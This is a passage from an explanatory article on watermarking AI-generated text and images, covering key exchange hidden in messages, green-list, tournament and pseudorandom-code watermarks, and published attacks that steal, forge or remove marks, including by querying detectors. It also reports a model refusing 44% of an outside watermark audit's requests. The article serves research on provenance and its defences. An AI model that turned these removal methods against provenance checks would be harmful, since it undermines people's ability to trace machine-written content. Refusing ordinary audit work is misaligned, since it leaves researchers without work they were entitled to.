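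Von Ahn and Hopper's *steganographic key exchange* can limit this. It hides a standard method for agreeing on a key in public. In an example with small numbers, everyone may know 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends back 19, computed the same way. Alice then raises 19 to the 6th power, Bob raises 8 to the 15th, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out the key from the two remainders they sent. Alice and Bob send those remainders as hidden payloads, so the warden doesn't notice the exchange either.

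This is slow, since a remainder of about 2,000 bits needs about 2,000 letters at one bit each. It also fails against a warden who can alter the letters, because he could replace the remainders with his own. But Alice and Bob can agree on a new key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards, along with their secret numbers. A warden who later searches both cells then finds nothing he could use on the letters he has archived.

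## How does a watermark work when its method is published and its key is secret?

Bob ran the same model on the same prompt as Alice, but someone checking whether a model wrote an essay usually has only the essay. Text watermarks therefore leave a signal that a checker can find with just the finished text and the key, even if the method is public.

### Where the randomness comes from

As before, the model turns raw scores into probabilities, and software draws each token at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "The weather today is cold and", where the next word could equally well be "grey" or "overcast". Asking the model several times produces both. A short weather report with seven such two-way choices has 128 equally good versions.

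Software generates random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same draws. In the methods below, the provider computes a new seed for each token by feeding the secret key and the few tokens before it into a pseudorandom function. To anyone without the key, the draws look as random as before. The checker recomputes each seed from the same preceding tokens in the essay and tests whether the seed favours the next token. In other people's writing, such matches occur only as often as chance predicts. The provider doesn't have to retrain the model, because the mark affects only the draw.

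### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described such a scheme in a November 2022 talk, which he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. For each candidate token, the pseudorandom function takes the key, the four preceding tokens and the candidate, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the candidate probability *p*, the software computes *r* to the power 1/*p* and chooses the candidate with the highest result.

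| Candidate | Probability *p* | *r* from the key | *r* to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 30% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| damp | 20% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Here the model writes "overcast". An unlikely token needs an *r* very close to 1 to win, and this keeps each token's chance exactly what the model assigned. In the earlier example, where "big" had an 80% chance and "large" had 20%, "big" wins whenever the *r* of "large" is below the fourth root of the *r* of "big". This happens 80% of the time, because the average fourth root of a random number between 0 and 1 is 0.8.

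The checker doesn't know the probabilities, which depend on the prompt, but can recompute *r* for every token in the essay and add up the natural logarithms of 1/(1 − *r*). In ordinary text each token adds 1 on average. If the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, a marked token adds 1.5 on average, because the model picked the one with the larger *r*. After 200 tokens, ordinary text scores about 200, give or take 14, and marked text about 300.

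Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a checker needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of the model's freedom, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the text required, and halving the entropy quadruples it.

A prototype needed a few hundred tokens to detect the watermark. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because the company worried that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor, according to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*.

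### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, with a new split for each position. The software adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of each green token before drawing the next token. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are the only candidates, each at 50%, and only "grey" is green, its probability rises to 88%. After "Barack", "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9%, which would still be at least 99.3% if "Obama" were red.

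This method changes the model's probabilities, unlike Aaronson's, but its detector is very simple. The checker rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Suppose the essay has 200 scored tokens. In text by anyone who doesn't know the lists, about half are green by chance, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the count is 130, the score is

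(130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2.

About one in 100,000 unmarked texts would score this high by chance. A checker with the wrong key builds unrelated lists, expects 100 green tokens in the same essay, and gets a score near 0. An outsider who has only the published method therefore can't tell whether the essay carries a mark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest accusing a writer only when the text scores above 4, which unmarked text does by chance about three times in 100,000. A university that checked a million honest essays this way would still wrongly flag about 30. With a threshold of 5 it would probably flag none, and in their tests the higher threshold only lowered the share of marked texts caught from 98.4% to 97.8%. These error rates assume that each scored token is independent of the others, which is false if an essay repeats "Barack Obama" 20 times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack".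 Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

The rates also hold only if the checker chose one key before testing. Someone who tries 100,000 random keys on an unmarked text can expect about one to score 4.2 or more, and could then claim to have marked the text with that key. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (Kahng and Liu, 2026) describes a watermark for chip layouts that guards against this. Its code is public and its single 32-byte key is secret, but the owner must also register a time-stamped commitment to the key before releasing the layout.

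The simplest green-list scheme has no secret key. It computes the lists from the previous token by a public rule, so anyone can check a text for the watermark and see which words to change to weaken it. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token text is green and an attacker changes 200 of them. If he knows the lists, he can make each changed token and the one after it red, which leaves 600 green tokens and a score of 6.3. If he doesn't, each change turns one token red on average, which leaves 800 green tokens and a score of 19.

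The provider keeps the lists private by generating them with a pseudorandom function that takes a secret key and the last few tokens as input. The number of tokens is a compromise between secrecy and robustness to editing. If each list depends on only one preceding token, an attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of the lists from many samples, but if it depends on five, changing one word changes the next five lists.

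### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the watermark that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic has used a version of it in Claude since August 2026. SynthID-Text hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, and the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. The software draws the entrants from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token enters several times. With three rounds there are eight entrants, for example four of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "damp":

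| Round | Scores from the key | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey 0, overcast 1, damp 1 | grey–overcast, grey–grey, overcast–damp, grey–overcast | overcast, grey, overcast (by coin toss), overcast |
| 2 | grey 1, overcast 0, damp 1 | overcast–grey, overcast–overcast | grey, overcast |
| 3 | grey 0, overcast 1, damp 0 | grey–overcast | overcast |

The model writes "overcast", whose three scores average 0.67. The checker recomputes the scores for every token in a text and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because the watermarking method favored tokens with high scores.

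The tournament doesn't change a token's overall chance of being chosen as long as each match has two entrants. Suppose "big" has an 80% chance and "large" has 20%. Both entrants are "big" in 64% of matches, and the two words meet in 32%. The key is equally likely to favour either word, so "big" wins half of those mixed matches, which adds 16% and brings its total back to 80%. With three or more entrants in each match, the watermark is stronger but the probabilities shift.

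Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds. Drawing a billion entrants for each token would be impractical, so they use an equivalent calculation on the probabilities. On one model with seven billion parameters, this calculation raised the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

Google tested the watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five measures, including correctness and helpfulness.

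This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make a single answer worse. But Dathathri and colleagues report that it makes answers more alike, which ratings of single answers can't show. The same four tokens always give the same seed, so two people who ask similar questions get similar choices. Within one answer, SynthID-Text avoids loops by *repeated context masking*, which draws a token without the mark if the same four tokens have already come up.

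### Short and predictable text

All of these methods need the model to have a choice. Suppose that at every position the model hesitates between two words, and that each is independently green or red. With a green-list bonus of 2, the result depends on how evenly the model is split:

| Split between the two words | Green tokens in marked text | Expected score after 200 tokens | Tokens for an expected score of 4 |
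|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 69% | 5.4 | 110 |
| 80–20 | 65% | 4.4 | 170 |
| 99–1 | 51.7% | 0.5 | 13,800 |

The 130 green tokens in the earlier example are about what 200 choices at 80–20 produce. At 99–1 the mark is practically absent. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has only one correct version, so there is almost nowhere to put a mark, except perhaps in the spacing. Even when every choice is 50–50, a text of 25 tokens has an expected score of only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 35 scores that high by chance.

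Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. They used a small model to generate about 500 texts of 200 tokens from the openings of news stories. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, a score of 8.4. At a threshold of 4, the detector missed 1.6% of the texts, all in the quarter with the least entropy. One missed text scored −1.13. It was an almost word-for-word copy of an Australian sports report, which the model had evidently memorised.

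This problem may grow as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be surer of their next token, and that training on human feedback can make a model's answers less varied. A low score therefore can't show that a person wrote the text, since it could also be a short or factual answer from a marked model, or any answer from an unmarked one.

### Marks that no test can find without the key

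A user who sees one answer can't notice Aaronson's mark, but one who sees many might. Suppose the model is evenly split between two words after the same four tokens. Aaronson's rule picks the same word every time, while an unmarked model would agree with itself 20 times in a row only about once in 500,000 attempts. (Aaronson suggests mixing in some true randomness, which also weakens the mark.)

Desyatirikov (2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*) looked for this kind of pattern in Claude without its key. The test has the model write a sentence that ends in a run of digits, then choose one of four fruits. If a keyed mark is active, the same digits should push the choice in the same direction whatever came before them. The test found the mark in a small open model that Desyatirikov had marked for comparison, but ten attempts on Claude Fable did not find one.

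One possible explanation is masking. If the provider treats the prompt as text that has already appeared, a model that copies digits from the prompt draws the next word without the watermark. In a redesigned test, Fable had to assemble the digits itself, and its choices shifted far more than those of two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. Desyatirikov still called the planned test inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, with some digits refused more often than others, and an open model with no watermark showed an equally large shift. Anthropic later watermarked those two Claude models, and one of them then developed the same shift, which suggests that a watermark caused it.

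This audit shows that finding such a mark from outside is hard in practice, but it doesn't rule out a better test. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set out to rule out every feasible one. They require three properties:

- *Undetectability*: without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the user picks the prompts and adjusts them after seeing each answer.
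- *Completeness*: with the key, the checker finds the mark in any passage that involved enough randomness.
- *Soundness*: text that somebody wrote independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

The first property applies Hopper and colleagues' test for hidden messages to a watermark. It holds only against opponents with limited computing power, and *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, notes that no scheme can make it hold against opponents with unlimited power. Alice wants the property for secrecy, but a provider wants it because it protects the quality of the model's output. If no feasible test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, then no feasible measure of quality can either, because such a measure would itself be a test.

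Christ and colleagues do this by ensuring that a seed practically never repeats. The software draws tokens normally and tracks how surprising the text has been, which they call its *empirical entropy*. A text that the model had a one in 1,024 chance of writing has 10 bits of empirical entropy. Once a stretch has enough, say 128 bits, the software feeds the whole stretch to the pseudorandom function and marks the tokens that follow. The chance that another answer to the same prompt repeats the stretch is about one in 10³⁸. If a user asks for a fixed text such as the alphabet, the empirical entropy stays low and the software adds no mark.

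Every scheme of this kind needs a key, because a method that let everyone detect the mark would contradict undetectability. Christ and colleagues add that the owner can still publish the key. The mark then stops being secret, but the text that ordinary users get is no worse than before. (Schemes such as *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) use separate keys for marking and for checking.)

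The long seed makes the mark fragile because changing one word in the stretch changes the seed, and the checker can no longer recompute the original. An editor who changes a word in every stretch therefore removes the whole mark.

### Codes that look like coin flips

In 2024 Christ and Gunn offered a way around this with *pseudorandom codes*. Like any error-correcting code, a pseudorandom code produces strings of bits, called codewords, that a reader can still recognise after some of the bits have changed. Unlike ordinary codewords, these look random to anyone without the key.

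In a simplified version, the key is a secret list of small groups of positions, with three positions in each group. Every codeword has an even number of ones in each group. An outsider doesn't know which positions belong together and sees only random bits. The key holder checks the groups. In unrelated text, about 500 of 1,000 groups come out even, give or take 16. In a codeword with a tenth of its bits flipped, about 756 do, so the mark is still obvious. (Real codes use larger groups and add some errors on purpose, because outsiders could find small, perfect groups.)

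The provider marks each answer with a new codeword, whose bits guide the choice of words. If two words are equally likely, a 0 selects the first and a 1 the second. If "big" has a probability of 80% and "large" 20%, the software always writes "big" when the bit is 0, but writes "large" only 40% of the time when the bit is 1. "Big" then appears in 50% + 30% = 80% of cases, which matches its original probability, and the word disagrees with the codeword in 30% of such positions. The decoder treats these disagreements as errors, just as it does later edits.

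That weakens the evidence considerably. With 30% errors, only about 532 of the 1,000 groups come out even, two standard deviations above chance, so this simplified code would need about 4,000 groups to match a green-list score of 4. No feasible test can find the mark without the key, and the mark survives scattered edits, but the provider needs longer texts to detect it.

Deleting a word is harder to handle than replacing one, because it shifts the position of every later word in the code. Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed undetectable text watermarks that survive even if an opponent inserts, replaces and deletes a fixed share of the text. The share has to be limited. Christ and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable. Someone can also paraphrase the text with another model, or ask for an essay in French and translate it.

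Pseudorandom codes can also watermark pictures. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses a pseudorandom code to choose the starting noise. In its experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark preserved image quality and survived alterations.

These marks meet the steganographic standard of undetectability, but they are still watermarks because the payload records where the object came from. They don't hide that a machine wrote the text, and a reader may notice that from its style.

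### Payloads that only the provider can read

So far the payload has only recorded that a text is marked. A provider may also want to record which account requested the text or which version of the model wrote it, without letting outsiders read that information. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a condition called *strong watermark secrecy*, under which every possible text has the same probability whatever the payload, so no one can learn the payload from the text alone. A green-list scheme could come close to this by using the lists as they are for a payload bit of 0 and swapping green and red for a 1. The key holder sees a large surplus of green or of red, while the lists look random to anyone else in both cases.

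Longer payloads need more text, even in a perfect scheme. A checker who looks for a million possible account numbers has a million chances of a false match, so the allowance for false alarms has to be shared among them. He and colleagues derive the best possible error rate for any scheme that keeps the payload secret. If the scheme also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and all possible texts are equally likely, the text must contain at least

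log₂(number of payloads) + log₂(1/false-alarm rate)

bits of randomness for the checker to read it without errors. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a plain "this is marked" needs about 20 bits, and identifying one of a million accounts needs about 40. Below this limit the errors rise steeply. With 39 bits the checker fails half the time, and with 30 bits 99.9% of the time.

Existing methods need far more text than this limit suggests. In the green-list example, 200 choices with 80–20 odds contain about 144 bits of randomness. The resulting score of 4.2 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, which a perfect scheme could achieve with 17 bits of randomness.

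## What can an attacker learn from marked samples or from a detector?

An attacker can learn enough to remove or forge a watermark without finding its key. Even if the provider keeps the key on its own servers, each marked text or image it releases reveals a little about what the key does. If the provider also lets people query its detector, the answers reveal more.

*Watermarking Security Part One* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) defines a scheme's *security level* as the number of marked samples an attacker needs to estimate its secret. Following Kerckhoffs, it assumes that the attacker knows the whole method. Security level is separate from robustness, since a mark may survive compression and noise even if an attacker can easily estimate its secret from a few hundred samples.

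They also define the secret differently, as the pattern that the owner's key generates, such as the +1s and −1s in the brightness example. An attacker needs only this pattern to remove or forge the mark, so he has no reason to look for the key.

### Averaging away the pictures

Suppose the owner adds the same ±2 pattern to every picture, and the brightness of any given pixel varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 50. In a single picture, this variation hides the mark. If an attacker averages 625 pictures, the standard deviation falls to 50 ÷ √625 = 2, the same size as the mark. The attacker can then guess the sign of the pattern at each pixel from the average and be right 84% of the time.

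| Marked pictures collected | Signs guessed correctly | Change per pixel that cancels the mark | Detector's average if he adds his guess, at strength 2, to an unmarked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 66% | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 625 | 84% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 98% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The detector in this example reports a mark whenever its average is above 1, so any pattern that agrees with the real one on more than three quarters of the pixels can forge the mark at the owner's own strength. An attacker with 625 pictures can therefore forge it even though he still has about one sign in six wrong. Because an inexact key can be enough, Bas and Furon's *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* measures security by the chance of guessing a key *equivalent* to the owner's.

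For marks of this type, Cayre and colleagues calculate the security level by dividing the picture's variation by the mark's strength, squaring the result, and multiplying by the number of patterns that share that strength. Here the squared ratio is (50 ÷ 2)² = 625, so an attacker needs about 15,000 pictures if the owner uses 24 patterns to carry 24 bits. Halving the mark's strength quadruples the number of pictures needed, but it also halves the detector's margin. Using a new pattern for every picture would prevent the averaging, but the detector would then need to be told which pattern to look for.

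### What else the attacker knows

Cayre and colleagues also analyse a scheme like the keyed pixel scheme described earlier. In their example, a picture supplies 512 bits, and the key determines which 64 of them hold the message and in what order.

An attacker who has only marked pictures learns nothing, however many he collects, provided the messages look random. If he also knows the messages, he can find the key from about nine pictures. A wrong position matches a given message bit by chance half of the time, so each picture halves the list of candidates, and nine pictures reduce 512 positions to one. He can then read, replace and erase payloads. If he has the unmarked originals instead, he can find which 64 positions the owner uses from about six pictures, but not their order. He can then erase a payload, but he can't read one or write a meaningful one.

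The protection against someone who has only marked pictures disappears if the payload never changes. If a studio put a buyer's serial number into every scene of a film, for example, the 64 digits would stay constant while all the others varied, and the buyer could see which they were. In simulations for a longer article, *Watermarking security*, the same team used independent component analysis to recover secret patterns from marked objects. Mallet and Bas later applied this method to pictures hidden in pictures.

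### One stolen picture

Attackers can break some newer image watermarks with far fewer samples. An image generator starts from random noise, called the seed, and a provider can put the payload there. Anyone with the model can run it backwards and roughly recover the seed that produced a picture. In Gaussian-Shading, the provider encrypts a user's identity number and uses the resulting bits to set the signs of the numbers in the seed. The watermark built on pseudorandom codes also puts its bits in the signs.

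*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) considers a customer, Eve, who wants to frame another customer, Camille. Eve knows the method and has some of Camille's pictures, but doesn't have the key. Encryption hides what the bits mean but not where they are, so Eve can see the signs of the values in Camille's seeds even though she can't decrypt Camille's number. If she makes a new picture from a seed with the same signs, it will carry Camille's mark.

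Gesny and Giboulot express this as a *security ratio*, the number of marked samples an attacker needs to do better than blind guessing, divided by the number of values in the seed. For both schemes, one picture is enough, so the ratio for the image generator Sana, whose seed has 8,192 values, is 1/8,192. This is consistent with the proof that pseudorandom codes are undetectable, because Eve doesn't need to detect the mark when she already knows that Camille's pictures came from the service and are therefore marked.

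Their own scheme, SSB, also uses a secret rotation, which mixes the numbers in the seed so that Eve no longer knows which combinations carry the bits. If SSB keeps the sign rule and the coded payload is half as long as the seed, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.1, or about 17,000 pictures for Sana. With other settings the ratio is infinite, because the marked seeds have the same variances and correlations as ordinary noise. This result applies only to principal component analysis, which uses only variances and correlations. Attacks that use other statistics might still succeed.

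### Counting green words

A green-list watermark can leak in a similar way. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) sent prompts to a marked model, counted which words followed which, and compared the counts with those from an ordinary model's answers to the same prompts. A word that follows a certain context much more often in marked text is probably green there. They then had another model favour the suspected green words to forge the mark, or avoid them to remove it. In the main experiments they had no access to the detector and no unmarked text from the target model. The queries cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices.

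In the main variant studied, forgeries passed the detector more than 80% of the time. On long texts, a popular paraphrasing program almost never removed the mark on its own, but with the stolen information it succeeded more than 80% of the time. No other method reached 25%. These results were surprising because the green list depended on the three preceding tokens and the candidate itself, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token contexts. But the scheme combined the tokens by taking the smallest of their hash values, so a single token often determined the list, and an attacker can easily count pairs of tokens.

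Outsiders can also check whether a model has a watermark to steal. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that use only the model's outputs to detect seven variants from three families of watermark.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes an attack designed to work from 10,000 marked texts, fewer than earlier attacks needed. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many attacks under the same conditions and counts an attack as successful only if the resulting text also passes an automatic quality check. One leading method's forgeries fooled the detector 98–100% of the time, but only 47–64% of them also passed the quality check. This method needs live queries and the model's own token scores, which not every service reveals. For removing a watermark, the stolen information often helped less than asking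 a language model to rewrite the text.

How easily an attacker can forge a watermark from samples also depends on the context length, the number of preceding tokens that determine the mark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tested stealing attacks against a variant of Aaronson's rule. The attacks forged the mark on most texts when the context was two tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it was three.

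### Editing a genuine text

The easiest forgery doesn't require a stolen list. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took a marked answer about Alan Turing and changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his nationality to American. The edited text still scored 5.98, the same as the original and well above the threshold of 4.

They also had GPT-4 make marked texts false by changing fewer than three words in each. About 94% still scored above 4, and of 100 they read at random, 92 were fluent and wrong. In another test, they could typically insert offensive words amounting to more than a fifth of a text's length without losing the mark.

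A robust detector still finds the mark after small changes, whether an honest editor or a liar made them. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust mark alone can't prove that content is authentic. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for pictures and warns that an attacker could copy a valid mark from a legitimate picture onto a harmful one.

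### Questions to a detector

Ingemar Cox, Jean-Paul Linnartz and Ton Kalker studied attacks that use the detector in the late 1990s, when companies expected to give the public watermark detectors. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Kalker and his co-authors asked whether someone who can only run a detector can work out its secret, and how much effort that takes.

An attacker learns little by testing a strongly marked picture, because the detector still reports a mark after almost any small change. Near the threshold, a small change can flip the answer, which shows whether the change weakened or strengthened the mark. An exact score makes this much easier to see. In the brightness example with a million pixels, changing one pixel by 10 moves the detector's average by a hundred-thousandth. An exact score shows that movement, and with it the pixel's sign, whereas a yes/no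 answer shows it only if the picture is already that close to the threshold.

A yes/no answer contains at most one bit of information, so learning a million independent signs takes at least about a million questions. Cayre and colleagues also estimate about as many tries as the pattern has elements. For the known schemes that use different keys for marking and checking, they estimate about the square of that number, or a trillion tries in this example.

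An attacker with access to a detector can learn the watermarking method as well as the key. *Estimation of Information Hiding Algorithms and Parameters* reports that a research team won an international contest to defeat an unknown watermarking system by reverse-engineering its algorithm from the detector's yes/no answers. A public detector may therefore undermine a company's attempt to protect a mark by keeping its design secret.

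Studies of language models found the same weakness. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (2023) reports that attacks are generally stronger when they query the detector while choosing replacement words. In the study by Pang and colleagues, the detector returned a confidence score, and the attacker could make a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. With these queries, the attacker lowered the Turing answer's score from 5.98 to 1.47 while keeping the text about as fluent.

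None of this showed how much worse a detector makes things, because attackers can also remove marks without one. Milis and colleagues measured the difference. They marked a model's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, about 360 tokens each, and attacked them with three levels of access. For forgery they started from human answers. The detector's false-alarm rate was one in a thousand. The table gives the success rates for schemes with a single key:

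| Attack | Scheme | No detector | Yes/no answers | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | Aaronson's rule | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Aaronson's rule | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rewriting | Aaronson's rule | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
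| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Aaronson's rule | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Detailed detector scores help an attacker a great deal, especially with forgery. He mostly uses yes/no answers to learn when he can stop rewriting, which raises his success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points and lets him change the text less, but they hardly help him forge. A single overall score is nearly as useful to him as a score for every token, because he can submit the text with and without a token and compare the scores.

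### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is therefore for the detector to return only yes or no, but then honest users can't tell a borderline case from an obvious one.

*Query limits* work best when the attack needs many queries. At 100 queries a day, the million queries in the brightness example would take 27 years, unless the attacker opened many accounts. The operator can also look for users whose queries cluster close to the threshold. Limits do much less against an attacker who rewrites a text a few times and checks each version, since this takes only a handful of queries.

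An operator who wants to return scores can also add noise to them. Pang and colleagues compute the noise from the text with a pseudorandom function, so asking about the same text again gives the same noise and an attacker can't average it out. In one of their tests, forgery through the detector fell to 0%, while detection accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%.

*Several keys* make it harder to steal a mark from samples, because each key leaves its pattern in only some of them. But Pang and colleagues show, in theory and by experiment, that more keys make the mark easier to remove. An attacker can compare answers that carry different marks and combine them into one in which the marks are weak. This lowered the Turing answer's score to 2.40. Milis and colleagues found that a second key made removal easier even without such comparisons. With two green-list keys instead of one, changing a tenth of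 the words removed the mark from 34.4% of texts instead of 8.6%.

Milis and colleagues also propose using two keys differently, by publishing a detector for one and keeping the other private. An attacker guided by the public detector mostly changes the public half of the mark, and the provider notices the imbalance because it can check both halves. They tested this against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to keep the halves balanced. When the attacker could see the public detector's full scores and changed a fifth of the words, 99.9% of the forgeries fooled that detector, and at most 44.7% also passed the provider's private checks. The extra check doubles the false-alarm rate on unmarked text, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

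Limiting the detector to vetted users prevents attacks guided by its output, as long as none of those users cheats or loses control of an account. It does not stop attackers from stealing the watermark from marked samples, making small edits to genuine text or simply rewriting marked text. People without access must rely on someone else's report of what the detector found.

### Removal without a key or a detector

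Even perfect secrecy has a limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt.
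- He can make random changes that often preserve quality and, repeated enough times, can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

To avoid false accusations, a detector must almost never flag text written without the key, so nearly all possible good answers must count as unmarked. An attacker who keeps making random changes, and undoes any that hurt the text, gradually drifts towards a random good answer, which is therefore very likely to be unmarked. He doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which scheme the provider uses.

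Suppose a text has 200 places where two words fit equally well, and a green-list mark has made 138 of the chosen words green, for a score of 5.4. The attacker picks a place at random, flips a coin to choose between its two words, and repeats. After about 60 flips the expected score falls to 4, the usual detection threshold, and after 400 it is 0.7. Zhang and colleagues used their general attack to remove the watermarks of three language-model schemes, as well as image-model watermarks, with only minor loss of quality.

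The assumption that an attacker can judge quality is easy to meet for a cover letter, or for a program that comes with tests. It is much less safe for legal or medical advice, where one changed word can reverse the meaning and the attacker may not notice. The false biographies of Turing show how small such a change can be. Li and colleagues also found that the attack that removed the most marks was not the best once they accounted for text quality.

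The assumption about random changes fails when a text has very few good versions, but such a text also has little room for a mark. A rhyming poem or a tightly argued proof is a harder case because it may have many good versions, yet changing one word spoils it unless several others change too. An attacker making small random changes would get stuck, though one using a model that rewrites whole passages might not.

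Both assumptions looked realistic in the experiment by Milis and colleagues. A three-billion-parameter model rewrote the answers of a seven-billion-parameter model and removed the mark from 70% to 90% of them without using a detector. However, the answers were to everyday questions, and the researchers measured how close the new text was to the old, not whether it was still correct. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are also better judges and rewriters.

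A watermark that isn't strong can still be useful. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that anyone can remove a watermark by replacing the text with random characters, so they count a defence as successful if removal leaves the attacker with nothing better than a public model could have written. Whether rewriting reduces the text to that level depends on what made the original valuable. Rewriting replaces a polished style with the rewriter's own, but the attacker probably keeps any idea or argument that the rewriter could not have produced.

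The impossibility proof covers removal but not forgery, so a provider may still be able to stop people from forging its mark even if it can't stop them from removing it.

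## Can a watermark be made for anyone to check?

A provider can let anyone check its watermark without letting them forge it, but nobody has found a way to do this that also stops people from removing the watermark.

The keyed watermarks described so far can be checked only with the secret key used to add them. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to want a watermark that anyone can check. People who wonder whether a machine wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to the company that runs the detector. And a company accused in court of generating an offensive text should not be the one to test that text for its mark.

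In *Which directions for asymmetric watermarking?*, Hachez and Quisquater list what industry hoped for in the early 2000s. The owner would embed the mark with a secret key, and anyone could verify it offline with a public key. Nobody could remove or alter the mark, even knowing the public key and the checking method. Hachez and Quisquater found that no scheme met all of these requirements.

### Publishing part of the pattern

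Frank Hartung and Bernd Girod made one of the first attempts at a publicly checkable watermark in 1997. In their scheme, the owner publishes the true pattern for some places and random values for the rest. In the earlier example, the owner of a million-pixel picture adds or subtracts 2 at each pixel according to a secret sign. If the published signs are true for 100,000 pixels and random for the others, a detector that uses them averages 0.2 instead of 2, which is still four times the chance variation of 0.05.

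An attacker can bring the public average down to 0 by picking one pixel in five at random and moving its brightness one step against its published sign. The owner's detector still averages 1.98, so only the owner can still find the mark. Adelsbach, Barni and colleagues (2005) add in *First Summary Report on Asymmetric Watermarking* that the attacker can also put the published pattern into a different picture, which then passes the public check. The two-key text watermark that Milis and colleagues propose derives from this scheme.

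### Publishing a property of the pattern

Other designers kept the whole pattern secret and published only a property of it. In a simple scheme of this type, a special case of one that Eggers, Su and Girod published in 2000, the owner sorts the pixels into random pairs and publishes the list. The owner also gives each pair a secret sign and, depending on the sign, adds 2 to both pixels or subtracts 2 from both. The detector measures how far each pixel is above or below the picture's average brightness, multiplies the two differences in each pair and averages the products. The result is about 0 for an unmarked picture and about 4 for a marked one, because 2 × 2 and −2 × −2 are both 4. The detector doesn't need the signs, so the owner can choose new ones for every picture, which defeats an attacker who averages many pictures.

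This detector needs a large picture. If brightness typically varies by 50, a single product varies by about 2,500. Reducing the chance variation to 1 takes 6.25 million pairs, or a 12.5-megapixel photograph. A detector given the signs reaches the same margin of 4 with 10,000 pixels.

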